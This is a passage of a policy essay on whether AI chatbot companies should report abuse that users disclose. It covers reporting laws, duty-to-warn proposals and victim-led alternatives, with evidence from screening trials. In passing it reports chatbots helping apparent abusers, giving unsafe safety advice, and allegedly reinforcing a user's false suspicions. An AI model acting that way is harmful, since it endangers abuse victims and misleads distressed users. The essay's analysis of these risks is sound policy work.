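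The law therefore covers only a small part of abuse at home. If a father uploads a sexual image of his daughter, the company must report it, but this law does not apply if he describes beating her. It probably also does not cover the boy who tells a chatbot that his swimming coach touches him, unless the case involves images, trafficking or online enticement. OpenAI may still report such a conversation, because it says it reports "child endangerment" as well as images.

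State law might go further, though nobody seems to have tested this. In states such as Wyoming, where everyone must report suspected child abuse, the duty might apply personally to an OpenAI reviewer who reads the boy's messages. The company could hardly train its staff on one national threshold if some of them had a stricter duty. A legislature that wants reviewers to have this duty should write it into the law and specify which state's agency they must call when the child lives in another state.

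American law lets companies decide whether to report most other dangers. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* describes another *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which found that OpenAI did not notify the police when it banned users who asked about biological weapons and poisons. The lawsuit over the alleged oleander poisoning shows that such questions can concern harm at home as well as terrorism. The companies argue that flexibility lets them deal with threats without obstructing legitimate research.

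A company's report may also lead to further disclosures. Police who open an investigation can ask for more data, and in the first half of 2026 OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of conversations and 28 emergency requests. If Robin and Sam share an account, a request about Robin's threats could also give the police everything Sam has typed.

### Whether companies should have a duty to warn

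The usual model for a wider duty is the *Tarasoff* case. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric patient at the University of California, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist notified the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that mental health professionals must take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person if they have good reason to believe that a patient seriously endangers that person. Those steps may include warning the person or calling the police.

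This is a duty to protect, though people often call it a duty to warn. A warning is only one way to meet it. All but four American states now recognise the duty in some form, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, argues that imposing such a duty on AI companies would clarify their liability. She reasons that the law may require people to act when they have special knowledge of a serious threat and can do something about it. Millions of users talk to AI companies' systems about relationships, mental health and violent thoughts, and most of these companies have software to find worrying conversations. Lior adds that a duty might be less controversial for them than for therapists, who owe their patients strict confidentiality.

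That last point seems weak in abuse cases. Chatbot users have less protection than a therapist's patients, whose confidentiality the law overrides only in defined cases, and many users don't know this. A victim who later discovers that the company shares conversations with the police may feel just as betrayed, and the hotline survey suggests that she would withhold more the next time.

Lior acknowledges three difficulties. Even trained clinicians are bad at predicting violence, and neither software nor content reviewers are clinicians. A company might also reduce its monitoring to avoid acquiring the knowledge that creates the duty. People often write about violence without naming a target, as Poddar had.

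She therefore proposes a narrow duty that begins only after software has flagged a user and humans have reviewed the case. It would initially cover only the most serious and credible threats. Human review matters because a flag alone proves little. The father of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who killed himself in 2025, alleges that Google flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content without restricting it. A plaintiff can argue that such flags show the company knew, but perhaps no person ever looked at them.

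Under the same condition, a company could avoid having to report by keeping its flags automated and never having an employee read them. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring companies to review flagged conversations, but then more strangers would read more private messages.

In cases of domestic violence, a *Tarasoff* duty would cover Robin's threat to kill Sam, much as it covered Poddar's threat. It would not cover Sam's account of being choked, because the dangerous person is not the user in that conversation and may not be a user of the company's system at all. It also would not cover years of controlling behavior without a serious threat.

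The case also shows why a company's duty may not end with a call to the police. The police knew about Poddar's threat, but Tarasoff didn't, so she couldn't avoid him or ask for protection. A company that learns of a plan to kill a former partner should ask the police whether someone has told her. Sometimes it could warn her itself and let her decide what to do next. But it would need a safe way to reach her, which rules out sending a message to a phone that Robin checks every evening.

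### Volokh's doubts

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, is sceptical of *Tarasoff*. People normally have no legal duty to prevent harm by their friends or adult relatives, and the California ruling went considerably beyond that principle. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty*, he responds to an article that proposes extending the *Tarasoff* duty to AI psychotherapy apps. He finds the argument legally plausible because judges created the duty and could apply it to new kinds of therapist.

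Volokh's larger worry comes from ordinary negligence law rather than *Tarasoff*. Under that law, someone who helps another person do something dangerous must take reasonable care. A car manufacturer helps a drunk driver in this sense, so a court might conclude that modern cars should report erratic driving to the police. On the same reasoning, Alexa might have to report questions that seem aimed at harming someone. Volokh suggests that people may have a right not to be spied on by the things they buy, and that courts or legislatures may have to limit negligence law to protect it.

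His argument applies to Robin's requests more directly than *Tarasoff* does. If the assistant forwards Sam's messages and keeps the log, the company has helped Robin, and a court could find it negligent without relying on a special duty to warn. But the company can avoid helping Robin by refusing the request, and it shouldn't need to report Robin as well. Negligence law could therefore push companies to build assistants that decline to spy on partners, which would help Sam more than a report would and reduce other users' privacy very little.

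Volokh's worry becomes serious if courts decide that companies must do more than refuse a request. A company afraid of lawsuits would then report many users whose requests it had already refused, including some who had innocent reasons for asking.

### Publishing the threshold

Another proposal would leave the reporting threshold partly to companies but require them to publish it. The NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 988 and 911* (the US crisis line and emergency numbers) deals with people who plan violence in private conversations before they have made any public threat or clearly broken the law. It separates how a company responds to its user from what the company tells the government.

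Under this framework, human reviewers would refer threats of serious violence to the police only if they were credible, specific and imminent. For content that is worrying but not clearly illegal, the company could choose its own response. A crisis line might help users whose violent thoughts are part of a personal crisis. Each company would have to maintain, disclose and follow a policy on violent users, with privacy protections, but would have no general duty to monitor. Regulators would judge whether the company had applied its policy in good faith.

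This framework addresses some of Lior's difficulties. A company that must publish its policy can't stop reviewing flags without someone noticing, and it has less reason to report everyone if it is protected when it acts in good faith. But a company could still publish a weak policy and follow it. The framework also offers little to abuse victims. Robin's explicit threat would qualify for a report, but the company would usually have discretion over whether to report continuing abuse, and a suicide and crisis line is not a domestic violence hotline. A good policy should therefore have a separate route for victims, with a different recipient.

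Companies disclose too little for outsiders to judge their thresholds for reporting. In a paper published on November 23, 2026 by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno examined what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta say publicly about violent content. Brinsa, who discusses this paper and Anthropic's two reports, complains that Anthropic's policies describe what the company may do but not who decides, how fast or against what threshold. The policies also omit what happens to conversations that fall below the threshold.

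If a company publishes a very detailed threshold for reporting, an abuser could word his threats to stay below it. That is a reason to keep some detection methods secret, but not to hide the general rule. A victim needs to know whether describing her injuries could lead to a police visit, and the company can tell her that without explaining how its software detects threats.

### Canada's bill

Canada has gone furthest towards writing such ideas into a law on chatbots. Soon after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, McGill University researchers Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged two federal ministers to bring chatbots under a new online safety regulator. Owen and Hayes wanted companies to disclose how they flag content, when they go to the police and how they handle cases across borders.

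They opposed making mandatory reporting the main response because companies would have to monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that "sits uneasily" with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. They also argued that reporting begins only when harm is already close, whereas safer design could prevent some of it earlier. They thought OpenAI's fear of excessive reporting was not entirely unreasonable, but they didn't think one company should settle the question alone.

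The Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) on June 10, 2026. Section 17 would require a new Digital Safety Commission to issue guidelines on when a company should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that an individual will kill or seriously injure another. The section does not itself create a duty to report. The bill also states that companies need not search their services for harmful content, although regulations may require them to block uploads of child sexual abuse material.

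Section 17 would cover more domestic abuse than OpenAI's present threshold. It refers to a risk from "an individual", who need not be the user, and the risk need not be imminent. If Sam types that Robin choked Sam last night and has threatened worse, this could well give reasonable grounds to suspect that Robin will seriously injure Sam. Read literally, the guidelines could therefore recommend a report based on a victim's own disclosure, and the section doesn't address the victim's agreement.

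The drafters may not have intended this, since the public debate was about a mass shooting. The commission could still avoid it by treating an adult victim's account differently from an attacker's threat, and the bill requires the commission to consider privacy and equality, among other things. It should make the distinction explicit, because otherwise a cautious company may report both.

Another section requires the chatbot to immediately interrupt the conversation when users say that they want to die, harm themselves or seriously injure someone, and to direct them to a crisis service where a human is available. Sam's account of being choked wouldn't trigger this, but a desperate remark about killing Robin would. Sam might then reach a person who can help, or might lose the conversation without getting help.

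Companies would also have to publish safety plans that describe how they decide to contact the police and how often they do so, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation* (2026) also promises transparency about chatbots' reporting thresholds in crises. This transparency may be the most useful part of the bill for victims, and it would be more useful if companies had to count reports about partners and children separately.

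The privacy objection is unresolved. The government's legal assessment, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists the right to be secure against unreasonable search or seizure among the rights the bill engages. The state would not read the conversations itself, but if its guidelines in effect determine what companies look for and send, courts may have to decide how voluntary a company's report is.

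In early December 2026, the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee and still had to pass the House and the Senate (CityNews, *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking*, 2026). Marc Miller, the minister responsible, told reporters on December 1 that he was open to reasonable amendments (HeadTopics, *Miller Open to Amending Digital Safety Bill C-34 Amid Censorship Concerns*, 2026). Most of the argument has been about censorship and the planned ban on social media accounts for children under 16. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) criticises the government for leaving dozens of important issues to later regulations. Parliament could settle one of those issues now by deciding whether a victim's disclosure can lead to a police report.

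### Which laws would cover abuse at home

Other new chatbot laws mostly concern suicide and protecting minors. California's, in force since January 2026, requires safety protocols and crisis referrals for minors and lets families sue, according to Owen and Hayes. Texas prohibits AI systems that encourage self-harm or violence. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* describes a New York bill that would ban chatbots from discussions "suited for licensed professionals". The article predicts that California's law will lead chatbots to answer any distress with a crisis number or end the conversation. Either would be a poor response to a victim who needs to work out whether it is safe to call.

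The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes a broader reporting duty. Article 18 applies to hosting services, which store information that their users provide. A hosting service that learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly tell the authorities. The crime may be past, present or likely, so a victim's account of a serious assault could qualify, with or without her agreement. The law's preamble gives trafficking, child sexual abuse and terrorism as examples. It is unsettled how far a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting, and European regulators should clarify this before a company decides to report every such account as a precaution.

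The table compares these laws and proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law or proposal | Status | What it requires | Whether it covers abuse at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| US duty to report child sexual exploitation | In force | A report to the national clearinghouse | Only sexual exploitation of a child, mainly involving images, trafficking or enticement |
| *Tarasoff* duties in American states | In force for mental health professionals | Reasonable steps to protect a threatened person | Serious threats against a partner or child, if courts extend the duty to AI companies |
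| Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act | In force | A report of suspected crimes that threaten life or safety | Possibly serious violence, including violence a victim describes |
| California's chatbot law | In force | Suicide protocols and crisis referrals | No duty to report it |
| Texas's AI law | In force | No AI systems that encourage self-harm or violence | No duty to report it |
| New York's chatbot bill | Pending | No discussions suited to licensed professionals | No duty to report it, and it might stop a chatbot from advising a victim |
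| Canada's Bill C-34 | In committee | Police notification guidelines, published procedures and crisis referrals | Serious violence, perhaps even when the victim is the one who describes it |
| Lior's duty to warn | Proposal | Action on serious threats after a flag and human review | Threats by an abuser, but not a victim's account |
| NYU's framework | Proposal | A published policy, with reports of specific and imminent threats | Mainly explicit threats by an abuser |

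None of these measures was written mainly for partner violence. There is a good case for a narrow duty to act on an abuser's explicit plan to kill, and the Zhou report is an example of what that duty could achieve. Legislators who want to go further should treat a victim's disclosure separately. If the victim is an adult, the law should let a company offer help without requiring it to tell the police what she disclosed. If the victim is a child, the law should name an agency that can investigate, as reporting laws for teachers already do.

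## Alternatives that leave the decision to the victim

An AI system that never reports abuse can still do a lot for a victim who wants help. It can explain what a shelter does, work through a safety plan or help write a statement for the police, and the victim decides how far to go. This avoids the main danger of reporting without consent, which is that the police may come to the door when the victim knows a visit will make things worse. But help that the victim chooses may not work, and researchers who tested the simplest kind found no evidence that it changed anything.

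### What an assistant can offer

The World Health Organization teaches health workers a routine called first-line support, which non-specialists can give. Its five steps, abbreviated LIVES, are to listen to the woman, inquire about her needs and concerns, validate her experience, enhance her safety, and support her in reaching services and people who can help. A health worker who follows the routine doesn't press her to leave her partner or go to the police.

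A chatbot can do a version of all five, though validation needs care. A nurse validates by telling a woman that she believes her and that nobody deserves to be hit. A chatbot that agrees with every suspicion about a partner could strengthen a false belief, as the lawsuit over the oleander poisoning alleges. A chatbot can take Sam's injury seriously without judging Robin's character.

People disclose more abuse when they are asked in private. *Electronic Health Record–Based Screening for Intimate Partner Violence* (Lenert, Rheingold and colleagues, 2024) compared a clinic's usual spoken questions with a more private method that used the computer in the examination room. The private method identified partner violence in the past year in 1.5% of patients, and the spoken questions in 0.1%. An assistant can't see who else is in the room, so it should start with something that would mean nothing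 to an eavesdropper, such as asking whether this is a good time for a longer answer.

Before asking for details, the assistant should explain who else can open the chat history, whether company staff may read the conversation, and when the company would go to the police.

An assistant can make a referral to a hotline more useful by explaining what the advocate does and whether the call costs anything, and by helping the victim decide what to say first. It should also ask what she needs most, because a woman who can't pay the rent alone may get more from a housing adviser than from a counsellor.

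An assistant helping a victim make a safety plan could follow the same steps as myPlan, a free app for victims of partner violence. According to *PROTOCOL: Technology-based and digital interventions for intimate partner violence*, the app explains the warning signs of an abusive relationship and estimates the user's danger with a weighted questionnaire called the Danger Assessment. It then asks her to compare her priorities, such as her children's welfare, two at a time, builds a plan based on her answers and points her to services.

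*A technology-based intervention to improve safety, mental health and empowerment outcomes* describes the precautions the app takes before any of this. It warns the user not to open it on a device her partner can reach, and asks her to set a four-digit code. It also gives her some general advice right away, such as packing a bag and hiding money and important papers, in case she never finishes the questions.

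The assistant can also help the victim keep records. She might note the date, what happened, any injury and who saw it, and save threatening messages in their original form. The assistant shouldn't polish her account, because a statement in a chatbot's prose may look less like her own memory to a court. It should also ask where she can safely keep the file, since the abuser may have access to a family cloud account.

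If Sam decides to go to the police, the assistant can help put the events in order and explain what officers are likely to ask. It should warn Sam that the police or a prosecutor may continue the case even if Sam later wants to stop. Sam can then choose when to report, perhaps when Robin is at work and a friend has a spare room ready, while a company that reports Robin can't plan around those circumstances.

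### A list of phone numbers

The simplest form of help is a list of places to call, but a large trial suggests it achieves very little. In *Effect of Screening for Partner Violence on Women's Quality of Life*, Klevens, Kee and colleagues (2012) recruited 2,708 women at ten primary care clinics in Cook County, Illinois, and randomly assigned them by computer to three groups.

In one group, women answered three questions about violence on a touch screen. Anyone who reported a recent injury or said she felt unsafe watched a short video in which an advocate encouraged her to seek help. She also got a printed list of hotlines, shelters and other services for abused women. In another group, every woman got the list without being asked any questions. The control group got only a list of general services, such as legal aid and counselling. The researchers interviewed 87% of the women by telephone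 a year later.

| Result after one year | Questions, then the list if needed | The list for everyone | General list only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical quality of life (0 to 100) | 46.8 | 46.4 | 47.2 |
| Mental quality of life (0 to 100) | 48.3 | 48.0 | 47.8 |
| Contacted an agency for partner violence | 5.2% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| Partner violence in the year before the trial and again in the year after | 10.2% | 10.8% | 8.8% |

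None of these differences is statistically significant. The groups also lost about the same number of working days and went to hospital about as often. Fierce Healthcare's *Screening for partner violence doesn't improve outcomes* reports that their use of health care still didn't differ after three years. Of the 346 women who recalled partner violence in the year before the trial, 68% experienced it again in the following year, and only 14% contacted an agency that helps abused women.

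The researchers therefore found no measurable effect from the list. They may have missed a small effect on calls for help, because the confidence interval for the group that answered questions runs from slightly lower odds of contacting an agency to more than double. Most of the women also reported no recent violence and had come to the clinic about something else. Someone who tells a chatbot that her partner hits her may be more willing to call for help. But the trial excluded women who couldn't be safely separated from partners who had come with them, and a phone number on a sheet of paper is probably even less useful to those women.

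In an earlier Canadian trial, researchers also alerted clinicians to possible abuse. MacMillan, Wathen and colleagues (2009), in *Screening for intimate partner violence in health care settings*, studied 6,743 women at emergency departments, family practices and women's clinics in Ontario. Half filled in a questionnaire about abuse before seeing the clinician, who received the result if it suggested violence. The others filled it in afterwards. According to I.M. Matters (2012), 44% of the screened group discussed violence with their clinician, compared with 8% of the other group.

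But the conversations didn't clearly reduce the violence. Among the women the researchers followed for 18 months, the violence recurred for 46% of those screened and 53% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 0.82, confidence interval 0.32 to 2.12). The researchers also lost touch with more than 40% of the women who had disclosed abuse.

The screened women reported no harm from the questions. *Exploring the uptake and framing of research evidence on universal screening* describes how some later writers dismissed the main result because so many women had dropped out, yet cited the lack of reported harm as support for screening. The dropouts weaken both findings, since a woman whose partner punished her for talking might well stop answering a researcher's calls.

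A chatbot that ends its answer with a hotline number offers a victim roughly what the Illinois clinics printed. It should still give the number, since this is easy to do and may reach someone who had never heard of the hotline. But a company can't claim that this protected the victim, and the 10 points the earlier decision rule gave a referral seem too many for a phone number alone.

### Help from a trained person

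Besides giving out phone numbers, advocates help a victim plan, deal with agencies and get access to housing or legal help. Cochrane's *Advocacy interventions to help women who experience intimate partner abuse* (2015) reviews 13 trials with 2,141 women, in which the help lasted from 30 minutes to 80 hours.

Brief advocacy (up to 12 hours) had no effect on physical abuse after a year in three trials with 558 women, but one trial with 110 pregnant women found less emotional abuse and less minor physical abuse. In two trials with 149 women, brief advocacy seemed to prevent about one case of depression for every four women who received it.

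Longer advocacy looks more promising for reducing violence, but the evidence is weaker. Among women who had left a shelter, those who received more than 12 hours of advocacy suffered less severe physical abuse two years later, and about one in eight benefited. The benefit did not appear at one year or three years, which would be odd if the advocacy had caused it. Cochrane rated this evidence low to very low in quality.

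Such help can easily seem to work when victims would have improved without it. *Systematic Review of ED-based Intimate Partner Violence Intervention Research* describes an emergency department trial in which some women saw an advocate who counselled them and made a safety plan, while others saw a social worker who assessed their safety and linked them to services. Both groups improved over time, and neither did better than the other. Many of the women would probably have improved anyway, because people tend to arrive in an emergency department at one of the worst moments of their lives. A company that surveys victims some months after they talked to its chatbot won't be able to tell whether the chatbot helped unless it has a comparison group.

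A chatbot could easily talk to Sam for more than 12 hours, but it wouldn't replace an advocate, who can phone a shelter to ask about a bed, go with Sam to court and notice when Sam stops answering. It would probably be more useful for helping Sam reach an advocate and supporting Sam during the wait.

### Safety plans on a screen

Interactive websites work more like chatbots. *Efficacy of a Web-Based Safety Decision Aid* tested isafe, a New Zealand site, with women who had experienced partner violence in the previous six months. Half used a version that assessed their danger, asked about their priorities and produced a personal action plan, while the other half saw a site with standard information. The researchers measured depression and violence a year later.

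*Technology‐based and digital interventions for intimate partner violence* describes a trial that compared a website offering tailored advice with a decent standard website. Tailoring had a detectable benefit only for Māori women. Those given the tailored site experienced less violence after six and twelve months, and had fewer symptoms of depression after three months but not later. A benefit in one subgroup can be due to chance, but it would be worth repeating the trial with more Māori women. The trial can't show whether either site was better than no site, because every woman had one.

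I-DECIDE, a similar site, led women through questions about their relationship, safety and priorities, and ended with an action plan. The researchers compared it with a site offering standard information. *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of a web-based healthy relationship tool* lists depression and self-efficacy, a person's confidence that she can cope, as the main outcomes. A woman can feel more capable while her partner hits her just as often, so a trial of a chatbot should also measure violence.

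Women who used I-DECIDE also couldn't go back and change their answers once they had finished, according to *Methodological and Ethical Challenges in a Web-Based Randomized Controlled Trial*. A chatbot needn't have this limitation. If Sam's plan depends on Robin working late on Thursdays and Robin changes jobs, a chatbot could revise the plan in a minute, provided Sam has a safe place to keep it.

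### How good the advice is

A chatbot can improve on a static website only if its advice is right. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) put questions about spyware, tracking and hijacked accounts, collected from earlier research, Reddit and Quora, to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots made for victims of partner violence, Ruth and Aimee. Experts checked 268 answers against advice from organisations that support victims.

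The answers were inaccurate, incomplete or ineffective in 81% of cases, and 60% lacked an important safety warning. Counting unsafe answers as faulty too raises the share to 86%. Most answers were at least partly right, so a typical bad answer was a plausible list with a mistake or a dangerous gap. In 21 cases the chatbots suggested a VPN, which hides a user's internet address but doesn't stop spyware already on her phone. They also told people to secure the Wi-Fi when the abuser lived in the same home and probably knew the password.

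The chatbots' most common safety failure was omitting advice to avoid tipping off the abuser. Almost as often, they failed to warn that a sudden change could provoke him. If Sam asks how to stop Robin from reading Sam's messages and the assistant says to change every password tonight, Robin will find out by the next morning.

Each chatbot got a single question and couldn't ask anything back, which made the test harsh. But the researchers also made it easier by telling the general chatbots to put weight on the victim's safety, which a frightened person might not think to do. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both general models, so the exact percentages are of little use for judging current ones. The types of mistake are still a good checklist for testing them.

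The researchers also asked 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse to rate the answers. Most felt at least somewhat confident that they could follow the advice. Aimee's answers inspired the most confidence but were also the most often unsafe (74%, against 54% for GPT-4o), so a company shouldn't count on victims to notice bad advice. Participants also rated the answers that experts considered faultless no higher than the rest, although this comparison is weak because only 22 answers were faultless.

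Participants raised the risk of retaliation 72 times. One thought that getting her own phone plan would start an argument because her spouse paid the bills. Many also found the answers too long, especially Ruth's, one of which ran to 692 words. A victim who has to read in secret needs a short answer that covers what to do that night.

Ruth and Aimee were no better than the general chatbots, even though the National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth. Both also answered about two-thirds of the questions that seemed to come from abusers. General chatbots can help abusers just as readily. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* found that four of the six it tested refused fewer than 1% of requests to write a message justifying digital abuse.

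A dedicated service could still be worth having if it kept conversations more private. Ruth runs on Claude and Aimee on an OpenAI model, so any promise of confidentiality depends on the service's agreement with the company that provides the model. Before a conversation starts, the service should state who can read it, how long it will be stored and whether anyone will ever make a report. An organisation that recommends a chatbot to victims should check these terms as carefully as it checks the chatbot's advice.

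Shah, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs*, studied a broader set of disclosures. Therapists wrote messages about suicide, partner violence, child abuse, neglect of dependent adults and other situations that would require a human therapist to consider a report or another intervention. The researchers checked whether six models named the danger, showed empathy, encouraged the user to seek help, gave a specific resource and invited the user to keep talking.

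Claude 3.7 had the highest average score, 0.88 out of 1, followed by Gemini with 0.67 and DeepSeek with 0.60. The other three models scored below 0.5. OpenAI's model always showed empathy but rarely gave a specific resource. Four of the six models never invited the user to say more. The scores are spaced about a sixth apart, so each may be based on only six messages per model. The models are again old ones.

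The scoring has a bigger weakness in cases of abuse at home. A model always gets credit for giving a hotline number and never for asking whether someone else can read the screen. A company that trained its assistant to score well on this test could make the assistant more dangerous for Sam.

Nobody seems to have followed victims who used a chatbot and compared them with victims who didn't. McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible No More*, searched more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 about chatbots and violence against women. Half of those were about Replika, a companion app.

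### Alerts to a parent or a friend

An assistant can also involve somebody the user already knows. ChatGPT can alert parents and trusted contacts, but these alerts are meant for acute distress and self-harm, not abuse. Parents get them by email, text message or phone notification, and only if they have linked their account to the teenager's, according to an April 2026 post by OpenAI.

Abuse can still set off either alert indirectly. A girl whose father beats her may well write that she can't go on, and her father may then get a message that she is in distress. The reviewers who read her messages could see that he is the cause, but OpenAI's post doesn't mention what they should do then. They should have a clear instruction to withhold the alert and use another route, such as a child helpline or, if the danger is serious, a report.

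Adults choose their own contact, which is safer but still risky because many people would automatically name their partner. Sam may have named Robin two years ago, before the violence started, or Robin may have insisted on it last week. If Sam later becomes suicidal because of the abuse, Robin will get the message and can use it as an excuse to watch Sam more closely.

The company could occasionally remind users who their contact is, let them remove that person without sending a notification, and let them name different people for different dangers. For violence, the user should normally send the alert herself, using a message she wrote in advance. For example, a text asking a friend to ring about a recipe would look harmless when Robin checks the phone.

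The friend also needs to know what to do, because a friend who rushes over to confront Robin could get Sam hurt. A version of myPlan exists for friends of victims, and *Concerned friends of intimate partner violence survivors* tested it with students on 41 American campuses. Students who had used it once felt better prepared to decide how to help than students who had seen a basic website. A year later the difference was no longer statistically significant. Sending a short guide with the alert might therefore work better than training a friend months ahead.

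### Answering Sam on a shared account

The table outlines a suitable response to Sam's question about a blow to the head, and how Robin might discover each part of it.

| Step | What the assistant does | How Robin might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | Says to get emergency care for repeated vomiting, a worsening headache, confusion, a seizure or difficulty waking up | Hears the speaker or reads the history |
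| Mention causes in general terms | Adds that hospital staff can help after a fall, a sports injury or an assault | In the same way, but the answer accuses nobody |
| Check for privacy | Shows the notice that every user gets with health questions: other people in the home may see this chat | Sees a notice that Robin gets too |
| Move somewhere safer | Suggests a private session, or a friend's phone or a library computer | Notices that Sam has gone out or borrowed a phone |
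| Ask directly | In private, asks whether someone caused the injury and whether Sam is safe tonight | Looks over Sam's shoulder |
| Offer a referral | Explains what a hotline does and asks how Sam could contact it safely | Finds the call on a shared phone bill |
| Agree on what to keep | Asks whether to save a plan or a reminder, and saves nothing by default | Hears the kitchen speaker read out the reminder |

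The medical advice comes first because a serious head injury could kill Sam before Robin does anything else. If Sam asks aloud, the assistant should stop after the general answer, because asking who caused the injury could wake Robin.

The general wording is modeled on the Illinois trial, where, for safety, Klevens and colleagues mixed partner violence services into a longer list. A woman could take that list home and say it was about parenting classes. The privacy notice works similarly, but only if everyone gets it, because Robin would soon learn what it meant if it appeared only when the assistant suspected abuse.

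Deleting the conversation isn't a complete solution, because Robin may notice the gap or may already have seen a notification on the other phone. The assistant's memory is a less obvious risk. If the assistant has stored that someone in the home is worried about a head injury, it might try to help by mentioning this when Robin asks about headache tablets.

In California, the assistant should also tell Sam privately that the doctor has a duty to call the police, but it shouldn't let that delay treatment if Sam has any of the danger signs.

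Sam may ignore all of this and go back to bed. The assistant shouldn't ask again the next morning on the shared account, but it can answer the next question just as carefully.

### When the victim can't decide

All of these alternatives require a victim who can weigh the options and act on one. A small child can't, which strengthens the case for a report, but the assistant's advice still matters. In the test by Shah and colleagues, a pupil wrote that a teacher wanted nude pictures. DeepSeek advised telling a trusted adult and, if that person didn't help, telling others until someone acted. This advice allows for the possibility that the first adult doesn't believe the child or is involved in the abuse.

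Even a young child can have a say in how help arrives. She may know that her father is out on Tuesdays, or she may want to talk to her teacher rather than a police officer. Asking her doesn't mean she has to decide whether anyone protects her.

Some adults can't make the decision either, for example because of advanced dementia or a severe intellectual disability. But a diagnosis alone doesn't show whether someone can decide. A man with early dementia may forget what day it is but still understand that his son is taking his pension, and know that he doesn't want the police to arrest his son. Another person may agree to a safety plan in the morning and forget it by the afternoon.

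A chatbot can't reliably tell which kind of person it is talking to, since confused messages can also come from drink, exhaustion or a poor grasp of the language. It should try to bring in somebody who can meet the person, such as a doctor or a social worker. It shouldn't automatically turn to the relative or guardian who normally makes the person's decisions, because that relative or guardian controls the person's money and access to the home, and may be the abuser. If the person clearly can't understand the danger and nobody safe is available, a report to adult protective services is easier to defend than one about Sam.

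Immediate danger to life is different, because the victim may be able to decide but have no time or no way to answer. Doctors treat an unconscious patient on the assumption that she would want to live. A similar assumption is reasonable if Sam types that Robin has a knife and then stops replying. Ideally, Sam would have chosen a code word in advance that means "send the police", so that nobody has to guess what Sam wants.

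Companies should limit this exception to violence that is happening or about to happen, when the victim could die if the company waits for an answer. A high score on the Danger Assessment means that a woman's partner may well kill her at some point. She needs to know that, but myPlan uses the score to shape her safety plan. If a company treated every high score as an emergency, it would override the decisions of the women who have the most reason to choose carefully when to act.

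The hardest case is a refusal during an attack. If Sam types "don't call anyone" while Robin is breaking down the door, Sam may be trying to calm Robin, or may know that Robin will stop at the door and that a siren would make things worse. An assistant can't tell which. It should connect Sam to a trained emergency operator if Sam will allow it, and otherwise immediately pass the conversation to a person at the company who can decide, which only works if someone is on duty at all hours.
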